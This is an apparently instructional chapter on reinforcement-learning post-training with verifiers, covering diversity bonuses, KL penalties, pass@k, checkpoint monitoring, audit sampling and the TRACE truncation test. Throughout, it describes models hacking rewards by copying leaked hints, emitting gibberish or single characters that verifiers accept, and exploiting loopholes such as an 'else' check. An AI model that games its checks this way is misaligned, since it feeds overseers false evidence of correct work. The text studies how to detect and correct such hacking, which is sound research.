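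Some diversity terms may encourage template collapse. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus (a reward for spreading probability over many outputs) acts the same way on every prompt. When the responses to a prompt all earn nearly the same reward, these terms dominate the update. *RAGEN-2* found that they can then erase the differences between responses to different prompts, while responses to the same prompt stay varied. Updating only on the prompts with the most reward variance made the reasoning depend more on the prompt and improved performance.

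Training on one prompt can also change how varied a model's answers are on others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different final answers that a model tried on each mathematics question. On questions it had not yet solved, the model trained with reinforcement learning tried fewer different answers than the original model did. Training had narrowed its answers on solved questions, and this narrowing carried over to unsolved ones, where the model still needed to search.

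### Repetition across a million poems

Repetition across prompts is hard to notice because each output may read well on its own. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million English poems from 16 open-weight models, covering 15 forms and 248 topics. The poems answered 70,680 requests, also written by language models, so the wording of any one request could not explain any repetition across the poems.

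The Jaccard index, which the rap reward applied to line endings, also measured the overlap in content words between pairs of poems by the same model with the same form and topic. The average overlap ranged from 0.082 for couplets to 0.159 for haiku. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral family began 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush".

The models produced a wide range of rhymes but relied heavily on a small set. Each model produced between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart, but the most common 1% of pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all uses. In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, that share was 12%. The comparison is rough because the human collection is far smaller and has a different mix of forms and topics.

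Matthews and Hamilton studied finished models without comparing them with earlier versions, so their figures show that the repetition exists but not that reinforcement learning, or any particular reward, caused it.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Studies of diversity terms usually report two success rates. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt passes the verifier, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts does. For a problem with success probability p,

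pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Developers average pass@k over a set of problems. A model that solves each problem in 5% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. Training that turns the first model into the second raises pass@1 tenfold and nearly halves pass@64.

Chen and colleagues measured a milder version of this trade-off when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, pass@1 on two hard test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They attribute the loss to continued updates on problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, pass@256 is already almost 1, so further training can barely raise it but can still make the model's outputs less varied. When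 they updated only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

Pass@k measures variety only indirectly, because it depends on whether any attempt passes, not on how many different solutions the attempts include. It also doesn't reveal exploitation when it is computed with the training verifier, because a trick that passes on every prompt gives 100% for both pass@1 and pass@k.

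### A bonus for distance from other samples

The most direct diversity term compares each output with the rest of its group. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, used two such measures for mathematics. One averages 1 − BLEU over the other samples, where BLEU is a standard score for shared word sequences. The other is the share of an output's formulas that appear in no other sample. The new reward is

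R′ = R + λd

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, d is the output's distance from the group, and λ sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose seven of eight samples are the same safe answer, the eighth is a different solution, and all eight pass. Without a bonus, every advantage is zero. If distance is 1 for different outputs and 0 for identical ones, each copy differs from one of the other seven samples and has d = 0.14, while the different solution has d = 1. With λ = 0.3, the rewards are 1.04 for each copy and 1.30 for the different solution. GRPO's advantages are then −0.38 and +2.65, so the update counteracts the concentration on one answer that a pass-or-fail reward alone allows.

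Compared with GRPO, the method raised average scores on three test sets outside mathematics by 3.2 percentage points. Its largest gain in pass@32 was 6.7 points on AIME 2025, equivalent to solving two more of the 30 problems.

Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that the bonus cannot change which policies are optimal. The theorem they rely on requires the added rewards to cancel over the course of an output, but in their derivation the distance of the finished output does not cancel. The guarantee therefore does not hold as stated, and two correct solutions can earn different totals, which is the purpose of the bonus.

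Other designs multiply a quality score by a measure of variety. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes two such methods for creative writing. One uses an output's average distance from its group, and the other, DARLING, uses a measure based on sorting the outputs into classes.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a flaw in training on such products. Making one output more common lowers the distance scores of its copies and raises those of other outputs, but the ordinary update treats all the scores as fixed. Suppose two possible outputs have rewards of 1 and 0.5 before multiplication. The average product is highest when the policy produces each output half the time. The ordinary update instead settles where both outputs have the same average product, which happens when the policy produces the better one two thirds of the time. That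 result may be perfectly good, but it doesn't maximize the average product.

### Why only passing outputs should earn the bonus

When a problem has few correct solutions, most of the extra variety that an entropy bonus encourages has to come from wrong answers. Gai and colleagues tested an entropy bonus applied to all outputs. It lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on knights-and-knaves puzzles, which averaged 1.5 correct solutions in their sample, and raised it by 3.4% on Countdown, an arithmetic game that averaged 15.7 solutions per problem.

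A distance bonus can also create a new exploit if it isn't restricted to correct answers. Hu and colleagues found that giving the bonus to wrong answers, or to all answers, led the model to exploit length. Giving it only to correct answers reduced the problem.

*ExTra* (2026) sets the bonus to zero for every failed output and adds it after GRPO has normalised the rewards:

advantage = GRPO advantage + γ × bonus

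Novelty can then never rank a wrong output above a correct one. Only the bonus separates the outputs in a group where all of them pass, and no output gets a reward in a group where all of them fail. *DSDR* (2026) also rewards only correct outputs, but adds the bonus before normalisation. It proves that groups of correct answers regain a training signal whenever their diversity scores differ.

As with penalties, the order matters because normalising after adding the bonus cancels λ when the bonus is the only source of variation in a group. Adding the bonus after normalisation keeps it as small as the designer intended.

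### A student test with graphs

A student course project compared a pass-or-fail reward with a distance bonus on a task where a program can measure variety exactly. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to construct graphs (numbered points joined by edges) that met conditions such as "six nodes, seven edges, connected, no triangles". A correct graph earned 1 point. The bonus was λ times the average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between a graph's edges and those of the other graphs in its group.

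Before training, 47% of groups on the hard prompts contained no correct graph and therefore produced no gradient under the pass-or-fail reward. With the bonus, every group produced a gradient, but only because the software gave the bonus to any readable graph, correct or not. If the bonus had been limited to correct graphs, groups with no correct graph would still have produced no gradient. In those groups, the bonus trained the model to write wrong graphs that differed from each other, which may help it search but doesn't teach it how to meet the conditions.

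The student first tested the models on the same 15 hard prompts used in training:

| Reward | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5% | 80.0% |
| Pass or fail | 17.1% | 66.7% |
| With bonus, λ = 0.1 | 16.3% | 73.3% |
| With bonus, λ = 0.3 | 14.6% | 93.3% |
| With bonus, λ = 1.0 | 14.2% | 73.3% |

The student suggests that at λ = 1.0 the model could get enough reward from varied wrong graphs to neglect the task. On eight hard prompts held out from training, pass@16 was 75.0% for the original model and 50.0% after pass-or-fail training. Four runs with λ = 0.3 averaged 53.1% and ranged from 37.5% to 62.5%. Each prompt accounts for 12.5 percentage points, so the result is inconclusive. The model that had reached 93.3% on its training prompts scored 50.0% on the held-out ones.

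The distance measure also has a loophole. The paths 1-2-3-4-5 and 1-3-5-2-4 share no edges, so their Jaccard distance is 1, but they are the same graph with the points renumbered. A model could collect the full bonus by renumbering one solution. The student measured the final variety by counting graphs that remain distinct after renumbering. On the training prompts, the share of such graphs among correct outputs rose from 81.5% with the pass-or-fail reward to 93.8% with λ = 0.3, so the model was not just renumbering. The loophole is a good reason to train on one measure of variety and test with another.

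### Shifting the update towards rare correct outputs

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), which Lochab and colleagues proposed in May 2026, needs no measure of distance between texts. Its objective for each prompt is

log Z − τ · KL(u ‖ q)

Here Z is the total probability of accepted outputs, q describes how the policy divides that probability among them, and u divides it equally. The policy that maximises this objective produces only accepted outputs, all equally often. In training, the method works as follows:

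1. Sample a group of outputs and keep the n that pass.
2. Divide each one's probability by the sum of the n probabilities to get its share, q̂ᵢ.
3. Give each a weight wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ · (1/q̂ᵢ)/Σ(1/q̂ⱼ).
4. Multiply its GRPO advantage by n · wᵢ.

Suppose two outputs pass, a safe one with a probability of 5% and a good one with a probability of 0.3%. Their shares of the total passing probability are 94.3% and 5.7%. With τ = 0.5, the method multiplies the safe output's advantage by 0.56 and the good one's by 1.44. The total advantage stays the same, but more of it goes to the rarer output. If every sample passes, though, the GRPO advantages are zero, so multiplying them changes nothing.

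Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points, while pass@1 fell by two points for the smallest model and by almost nothing for the others. The largest single-benchmark gain over GRPO highlighted in the paper, 10 points on AIME 2024, is three problems out of 30. The average share of formulas unique to one correct solution also rose, from 0.182 to 0.215, which is more direct evidence of variety than pass@k.

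Differential smoothing, from Gai and colleagues, uses each output's own probability π(y|x). It changes the advantage A as follows:

- If the output passes: A − γₚ log π(y|x)
- If it fails: A + γₙ log π(y|x)

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so rarer outputs gain more when they pass and lose more when they fail. On Countdown, the researchers used γₚ = 0.03 and γₙ = 0.01. Because they add the term after normalisation, it still has an effect when every sample passes.

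In mathematics, differential smoothing scored 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than GRPO on pass@1 and 0.5 to 6.7 points higher on pass@64. In a separate comparison, GRPO scored 9.5 points higher than the original model with one attempt but 3.8 points lower with 8,192. Differential smoothing scored higher than the original model in both cases, by 12.7 and 1.6 points.

Both methods depend on the probability of a whole text, which falls with every added token. Unless the software corrects for length, a solution can look rare and valuable just because it is long or odd.

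### A KL penalty that favours coverage

The usual KL penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the policy's outputs. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs instead, so it grows when the policy stops producing something the reference model produces, such as one of two solutions that each have half the reference model's probability.

| Policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
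| Produces one solution 99.9% of the time and the other 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| Produces each 45% of the time, and a new output 10% of the time | 1.06 | 0.11 |

The new output in the second row had a probability of one in a million under the reference. Forward KL strongly penalizes losing a solution but barely penalizes adding this new output. That is a serious weakness for a designer worried about exploitation, because the new output may be a shortcut. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with bell curves. When they moved 5% of the probability to a new peak, forward KL stayed near 0.05 however far away the peak was, while reverse KL grew with the square of the distance.

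In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used forward KL to preserve solutions. Before training, their model attempted each problem eight times. Problems it already solved reliably went into a rehearsal set, where forward KL pushed the model to keep giving the reference model's correct answers. The rest went into an exploration set with no KL penalty. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries and tested it on Bird, the benchmark it had trained for, and on Spider, which uses different databases.

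| Method | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL with rehearsal | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |

On Bird, the direction of the penalty made no visible difference. On Spider, forward KL preserved more of the original model's range, although it still lost 7.5 points. Rehearsing correct answers may explain as much of this difference as the direction does.

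In mathematics, by contrast, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more random than the task required. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the trade-off between validity and coverage in a very simple model that chooses each token from the previous one alone. With reverse KL and β = 0.02, 99.6% of outputs were valid but variety almost disappeared. The policy that best covered the target distribution, as measured by forward KL, produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. A model too simple to represent all the valid outputs and no others has to give up either validity or coverage.

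Forward KL doesn't guarantee variety either. Suppose one strategy starts with 20% of the probability and its average reward is 0.1 higher than every other strategy's, with β = 0.01. Huang and colleagues derived a bound that limits all the other strategies together to at most 8% at the optimum, compared with less than 0.02% under reverse KL. If the leading strategy is a shortcut, it still gets at least 92% under forward KL.

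### When the false positives are varied too

Restricting a bonus to passing outputs helps only if the verifier is accurate. Suppose a phonetic verifier accepts any line ending in the vowels a-i-a-a-u, and four samples pass. Two end in Japanese phrases and two in invented strings. The distance between two endings is the share of their five syllables that differ, position by position, and the bonus is 0.3 times the average distance.

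| Ending | Meaning | Average distance | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *wakiagaru* | "surging up" | 0.93 | 1.28 | −1 |
| *takihanatsu* | "ignite and release" | 0.93 | 1.28 | −1 |
| *zapiyadagu* | none | 1.00 | 1.30 | +1 |
| *pabizamafu* | none | 1.00 | 1.30 | +1 |

The two real phrases share the syllable *ki*, so they are slightly more similar to the rest of the group than the invented strings are. Without the bonus, all four would have an advantage of zero. With it, the invented strings score higher, and normalisation turns a gap of 0.02 into a strong preference for them. Random strings can be as varied as the verifier allows because they don't have to reuse syllables, words and grammar as real language does.

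Methods based on probability have the same flaw. If a real phrase has a probability of one in a hundred and an invented string one in a million, differential smoothing with γₚ = 0.03 adds 0.14 to the phrase's advantage and 0.41 to the string's. UCPO's target, a policy that produces all accepted endings equally often, is worse still. With ten possible consonants for each of the five vowels, 100,000 endings would pass. If a hundred of them made sense, that policy would write gibberish 99.9% of the time.

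The same target works well against a shortcut that takes one fixed form, such as a stock phrase. In the earlier example of one safe output and a hundred good ones, ordinary training pushed the safe output to 97%, while an equal division would hold it to 1 in 101. But diversity terms can also promote a shortcut that takes countless forms, such as random syllables. To prevent this, a designer needs to check that outputs are meaningful before applying the bonus.

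### How much of the evidence concerns exploitation

The gains from distance bonuses, UCPO, differential smoothing and forward KL are mostly in pass@k on mathematics and database queries, where an accepted answer is usually correct. They are good evidence that training can preserve more of a model's correct solutions, but they do not show that it produces fewer false positives, because the experiments did not count false positives.

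Most of the evidence about exploitation concerns the harm diversity terms can do. Hu and colleagues saw a model exploit length when wrong answers could earn the bonus. The student project's result at λ = 1.0 fits the same explanation, but one run on 15 prompts cannot confirm it. The finding that forward KL misses new behavior comes from a simulation, and the preference for gibberish in the rhyme example comes from a calculation.

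Researchers could test this directly with the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues. They could train one model on the original label check and another on the same check plus a diversity term, then use the renamed puzzles to count each model's shortcuts. The diversity term might not reduce shortcuts, because lists of train names can vary in wording and order.

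## Monitoring outputs during training and choosing a checkpoint

A verifier gives false positives the same reward as correct outputs, so an increase in either raises the mean reward by the same amount. Moya and colleagues trained a small model whose pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, which looks like success on a plot of the mean reward, but its share of correct outputs fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

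They also proved that the rest of the training log cannot show whether the accepted outputs are correct. Two hypothetical versions of a run could have the same model, prompts and random seeds, but with every accepted output correct in the first and some wrong in the second. If the verifier returns the same verdicts in both, training makes the same updates, and the logs match in every sampled text, probability and gradient. An alarm computed only from the log must then go off in both runs or in neither, so it either gives a false alarm in the first or misses the errors in the second.

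The proof assumes that nothing is known about correctness beyond the verifier's results, but people usually know more. Anyone who reads the same couplet under both "burn" and "iris" can see that something is wrong. Monitoring works by finding outputs that people should read in this way, and by checking a sample of outputs with something better than the training verifier.

### A monitoring routine

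A developer can sample one output for each of several hundred fixed prompts at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). If the sampling settings are also fixed, any change in the outputs comes from the model or from sampling noise. Each warning sign in these outputs can also have an innocent cause.

| Measure | Sign of trouble | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest output across prompts | It rises although the prompts need different answers | Many prompts have the same right answer |
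| Distinct word sequences | Their share falls | Outputs are longer or follow a required format |
| Length distribution | Outputs shrink to a few tokens, or grow with no gain in accuracy | Easy problems need less working and hard ones more |
| Each reward term | An easy term rises while correctness stalls or falls | The model is learning the easy term first |
| Entropy | It drops quickly towards zero | The model has become confident of right answers |
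| KL distance | It jumps, or climbs while accuracy on new problems falls | Useful learning also moves the model |
| Zero-variance groups | Their share approaches 100% | The model has solved the training problems |

The most common output is easiest to find after removing differences in spacing and capitalization. On a four-option test, the most common letter always makes up at least a quarter of the answers, so a fair baseline is the share of the most common letter in the answer key. Reasoning traces need a separate count, because counting only answers would not have revealed the problem in the cybersecurity model whose traces shrank to "No" while its answers stayed correct. If a policy rotates evenly among twenty stock outputs, each makes up only 5% of the total, so it is worth plotting the combined share of the top twenty as well.

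The second measure divides the number of different word sequences of a given length by the total number of sequences of that length. "Toku toku toku toku" contains three two-word sequences, all identical, so it scores 1/3. Longer texts repeat common phrases more often, so the samples compared should be the same length at every checkpoint. Random strings score close to 1, so a sudden rise is also suspicious. Accuracy may not reveal a loss of variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five evaluations while output diversity fell 6.5-fold.

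Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) gives rough thresholds for several of the other measures. These thresholds come from one developer's own runs and are only starting points. In those runs, the warning signs usually appeared 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly broke.

Length plots should include the share of outputs cut off at the token limit. In Verma's first attempt at an arithmetic game, the limit was 256 tokens and every output hit it, so none could earn the reward for a finished answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 3% were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. The token limit was the only fault in the first run, although the results made the task look too hard for the model.

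Plotting each reward term separately can reveal when a proxy no longer tracks the goal. The plots are most useful alongside a stricter measure that is not part of the reward. Verma rewarded a search agent for partial overlap between its answer and the reference. That reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A broken answer parser can produce a similar gap. In another of the book's cases, a model used up its 512 tokens on reasoning, and the parser took a number from the middle of the working as the answer. With a longer limit and a strict parser, the model scored 90.5%, about the same as the model it was trained from.

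Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Using natural logarithms, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33, and a 98–2 choice has an entropy of 0.10. Verma recommends intervening when the average entropy per token stays below 0.10 for ten steps. Such certainty may be justified on arithmetic but rarely is on lyrics.

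KL distance shows that the model has changed but not whether the change is good. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* compared a model trained with access to a loophole and one trained without it, and found that KL distance and reasoning length moved in similar ways in both runs. Verma suggests a limit of about 0.5, but some software adds KL over the tokens of an output and some averages it, so a limit carries over only between runs that compute KL the same way. The calculation can also be wrong. Bajaj describes a bug in a KL correction in TRL, a widely used training library, that replaced each token's probability ratio with the average for the whole sequence. The loss still fell normally, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification.

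### Saturation and advantage collapse

A reward curve can flatten because the model has learned what the task can teach it, which Verma calls saturation. It can also flatten because most groups have zero reward variance and so provide no training signal, which the book calls advantage collapse. This differs from the usual meaning of collapse, a narrowing of outputs, although a policy that always writes the same output causes both.

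Training further after saturation wastes computing time. After advantage collapse, the model may still have more to learn, but the developer has to change the problems or the reward. Verma distinguishes the two by checking how much rewards vary within each group. If most groups have no variance, the signal has collapsed. If rewards still vary within groups and the overall reward is near a sensible ceiling, the run is saturated.

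A model that has mastered the task also produces mostly zero-variance groups, so the developer should plot all-pass and all-fail groups separately, as the book does in its list of measures. Many all-fail groups mean that the problems are too hard. Many all-pass groups mean that the model has either solved the problems or found a trick that always works, and only an audit can tell which.

A developer can easily misread these plots. In one of the book's runs, a 32-billion-parameter model was training on hard competition mathematics with a pass-or-fail reward and eight attempts per problem. The reward and the loss were both exactly zero in about 70% of steps. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48 and that the model was learning from them.

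From those two figures, the average reward over all steps was about 0.3 × 0.48, or 14%. If every problem had been equally hard, all eight attempts in a group would have failed only 29% of the time. The set must therefore have included some problems that the model solved about half the time and many that it almost never solved. Removing the hardest problems would have avoided most of the wasted steps.

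In an earlier run on a different task, no output ever passed, so the reward was zero for all 156 steps. Unlike the later run, it had no mixed groups (groups containing both passing and failing outputs), which a developer can check for within the first few steps.

Verma combines the reward, the zero-variance share and held-out accuracy (accuracy on problems not used in training) as follows.

| Reward | Zero-variance groups | Held-out accuracy | Likely explanation | Response |
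|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Few or moderate | Not yet moving | Scores lag behind learning | Wait |
| Flat | Many | Flat | Advantage collapse | Change the problems or the reward |
| Flat | Many | Rising | Learning from the mixed groups | Continue |
| Rising | Any number | Falling | Exploitation | Stop and audit |

The last row is reliable only if something other than the training verifier measures held-out accuracy.

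### When accepted errors outgrow correct answers

Moya and colleagues worked out when exploitation grows under a fixed verifier. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output and that training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. Let p be the pass rate and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, so the probability of a correct output is p(1 − q). Correctness falls whenever

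p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because more outputs pass. Suppose p is 0.60 and q is 0.30, and a small update raises p, and therefore the reward, by 0.02. If q rises by 0.01, the loss is 0.006 and the gain is 0.014, so the model improves. If q rises by 0.03, the loss is 0.018, which exceeds the gain, so the model gets worse.

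Whether q rises depends on how the three kinds of output share the model's parameters. Let s be the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the log-probability of one kind of output fastest, with G for correct outputs, H for accepted errors and N for rejected outputs. The logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to correct outputs then changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

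Leakage is the product of the two differences. It is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. Learning the answer format, for example, might make leakage positive if the shortcut needs only the right format. Negative leakage means learning the task works against the shortcut.

The term with q, called hack bias, is never negative. It grows with the share of errors because accepted errors supply more of the reward signal as they become more common. Exploitation can therefore reinforce itself once it passes a certain level. In the simplest case, with one output of each kind and a separate logit for each, the whole expression reduces to the rule derived earlier that the more common of any two accepted outputs becomes even more common relative to the other.

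Simulations with a small artificial policy show why one early check is not enough. All the runs started with a pass rate of two thirds. Correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted outputs were errors at the start, and fell throughout when 50% were. At 30%, it rose at first and then fell, so an early audit would have missed the later decline.

The researchers also proved that no method relying only on the training log can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct outputs. The log would be the same if the accepted errors and correct outputs swapped places, so an update that removes errors in one case would remove correct outputs in the other. The result covers KL penalties and diversity terms computed from the outputs alone. These may help on a particular task, but any guarantee needs information about correctness from outside the verifier.

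### Correcting the update with audits

An audit gives the true label of an accepted output. Moya and colleagues use these labels to lower the probability of outputs found to be wrong. Because all outputs depend on the same parameters, this correction could also make correct outputs less likely. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the pass rate, so any probability taken from accepted errors must go to correct outputs.

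The mathematical guarantee holds only if the audits cover all the errors the policy produces and the correction is stronger than the reward's incentive to produce them. In practice, the method can audit a random fraction of accepted outputs and weight each error it finds by the inverse of that fraction. If it audits a quarter of them, each error counts four times, so the estimate is right on average but noisier than with a full audit.

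They tested the method on a digit-replacement task. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule, such as "replace 1 with 12 and 2 with 21". For 112122, the right answer is 121221122121. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Every prompt also contains a hint. Its last two digits are right, but at least one of its first ten is wrong, so a model that copies the hint always passes with a wrong answer.

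The researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of correct solutions (30%), copied hints (30%) and answers that the verifier rejects (40%). They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with 16 outputs per round, no KL penalty and five seeds per method. The table shows average results on test prompts.

| Method | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
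| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction, all accepted outputs audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Correctness fell in every GRPO run and rose in every corrected run. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The step that protects the pass rate mainly saved time. After five rounds, the fully audited version had reached 85.0% correctness on a separate set of prompts with this step, compared with 65.6% without it, but the version without it finished slightly higher on the test prompts, at 98.4%.

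This is strong evidence that a few dozen labels can reverse exploitation that is already common, but weaker evidence about rare exploits. The model had learned to copy hints before reinforcement learning began, so more than half of its accepted outputs were errors from the start. If only 3% had been errors, 72 audits would have found about two. The audit labels were also always right, whereas human or model auditors can make mistakes. The experiment did not test the simpler alternative of setting the reward of each audited error to zero.

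### An audit of mathematics training

In a larger study, *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used audits only for monitoring. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with several verifiers. One was a rule-based checker. The others added a small language model to recheck answers the rules had rejected, because rule-based checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average. One version of the small model was an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model, and another was the same model after extra training in checking answers.

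At each checkpoint, GPT-4o rescored the model's responses to 1,000 training problems. In an earlier comparison on 1,000 examples, GPT-4o's labels agreed with those of two people with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

After about 450 iterations, the reward from the specially trained verifier rose sharply above GPT-4o's score, which later dropped steeply. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish. The rewards from the rule-based checker and the ordinary model stayed close to GPT-4o's score throughout.

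A test before reinforcement learning would have favoured the wrong verifier. Among correct answers that the rules had rejected, the verifier with extra training recognised 62%, up from 49% before that training, and its acceptances were more reliable. Yet the best checkpoint from the run that used it averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the run with the ordinary model and 55.0% for the rules alone. The test used normal answers, so it did not measure how the verifier would handle the abnormal ones that the policy later produced.

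Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of trick answer on each verifier. The ordinary model accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, although the policy had never exploited this. A stronger policy may find a weakness that went unused in an earlier run. They also trained with a verifier that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. This verifier had resisted nearly all the tricks, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score.

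An audit can use any check that is more accurate than the training verifier but too slow or expensive to run on every output, such as human review, a larger test suite or a second run on a renamed copy of the problem. Some of the audited outputs should be chosen at random, because only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the exploitation rate. A separate batch can target the most suspicious outputs, such as the most common ones and those whose reward has risen most. If the audit labels are also used in training, as in the digit task, the developer needs a different check for the final evaluation, because the policy may learn to produce errors that the audit misses.

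### How many outputs to audit

If a share r of outputs uses an exploit, a random sample of n outputs has a 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ chance of including at least one that does. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − r). If r is 3%, this is 2.996/0.03046 = 98.4, so the audit needs 99 outputs.

| Share of outputs using the exploit | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

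If 99 outputs contain no exploit, the developer can be fairly confident that the exploit rate is below about 3%, but not that it is zero.

The samples must be independent, which usually means one output per prompt. Suppose an exploit appears in every output for 3% of prompts and never elsewhere. Twelve groups of eight contain 96 outputs but cover only twelve prompts, so the chance of seeing the exploit is 31%. Auditing only accepted outputs makes exploits easier to find. If half of all outputs pass and 3% of all outputs are exploits, then 6% of accepted outputs are exploits, and 49 independent samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

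An auditor that misses some exploits needs a larger sample. The panel of language models that Ren and colleagues used to find shortcuts in mathematics missed 39% of those that experts had confirmed. At that miss rate, finding an exploit that appears in 3% of outputs would take a sample of 163. An auditor that wrongly flags 2% of good outputs would also raise about two false alarms in a sample of 99, so a person should check whatever it flags.

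Finding one case of exploitation takes far fewer samples than measuring a trend. If the exploitation rate doubles from 3% to 6%, two audits of 99 outputs should find about three cases and then six, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 1,000 outputs in each audit, counts near the expected 30 and 60 would be clear evidence of a rise.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Reading the reasoning trace may not expose a shortcut, because a model can take the answer from a leak in the prompt and still write a plausible derivation. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* introduced a test called TRACE, unrelated to Kim and Yang's reward of the same name, that measures how much of the trace the model needs before it can pass. It rests on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem. The test has four steps:

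1. Cut the trace at several points, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through.
2. At each cut, add the marker that ends the reasoning and make the model answer at once.
3. Sample several answers and average their rewards.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the trace kept, and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose a model that solves the problem earns average rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its trace. The area under this reward curve is about 0.33. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of about 0.93. An area is suspicious if it exceeds the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

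The researchers tested this by planting loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. In one mathematics version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. One programming verifier passed any program containing the word "else". The researchers labeled each output by checking whether it would still have passed without the loophole, or with a wrong hint in place of the right one.

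For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on leaked mathematics answers, the test detected exploitative outputs with an F1 score close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the full traces scored about 0.7. On programming problems with leaked solutions, the test scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the traces scored below 0.1. When only some of the mathematics training data had a loophole, the test still scored above 0.8.

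TRACE can also help locate an unknown loophole. The researchers sorted outputs into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model how the clusters differed. The model correctly identified the problem numbers as the leak.

TRACE needs no correct labels. This is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues because TRACE adds two assumptions, that cheating is easier than honest work and that the original model did not already cheat. Both assumptions can fail. If a problem is easy enough to answer immediately, an honest model also passes early. A model that has learned to keep writing after it has found the answer also gets a high score. TRACE cannot score an output with no reasoning, so the researchers had to leave out a 1.5-billion-parameter model that exploited the "else" loophole and stopped writing traces altogether. A plot of trace length is a better way to detect that failure.

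### Stopping, rolling back and choosing a checkpoint

The evidence supports a few rules, although none of the studies cited here compares one set of stopping rules with another.

Limits are best set before the run, because a developer who has watched a curve for two days is badly placed to decide what counts as failure. Reasonable limits include a minimum entropy, a maximum audited exploitation rate and a number of steps after which a run with no mixed groups must stop.

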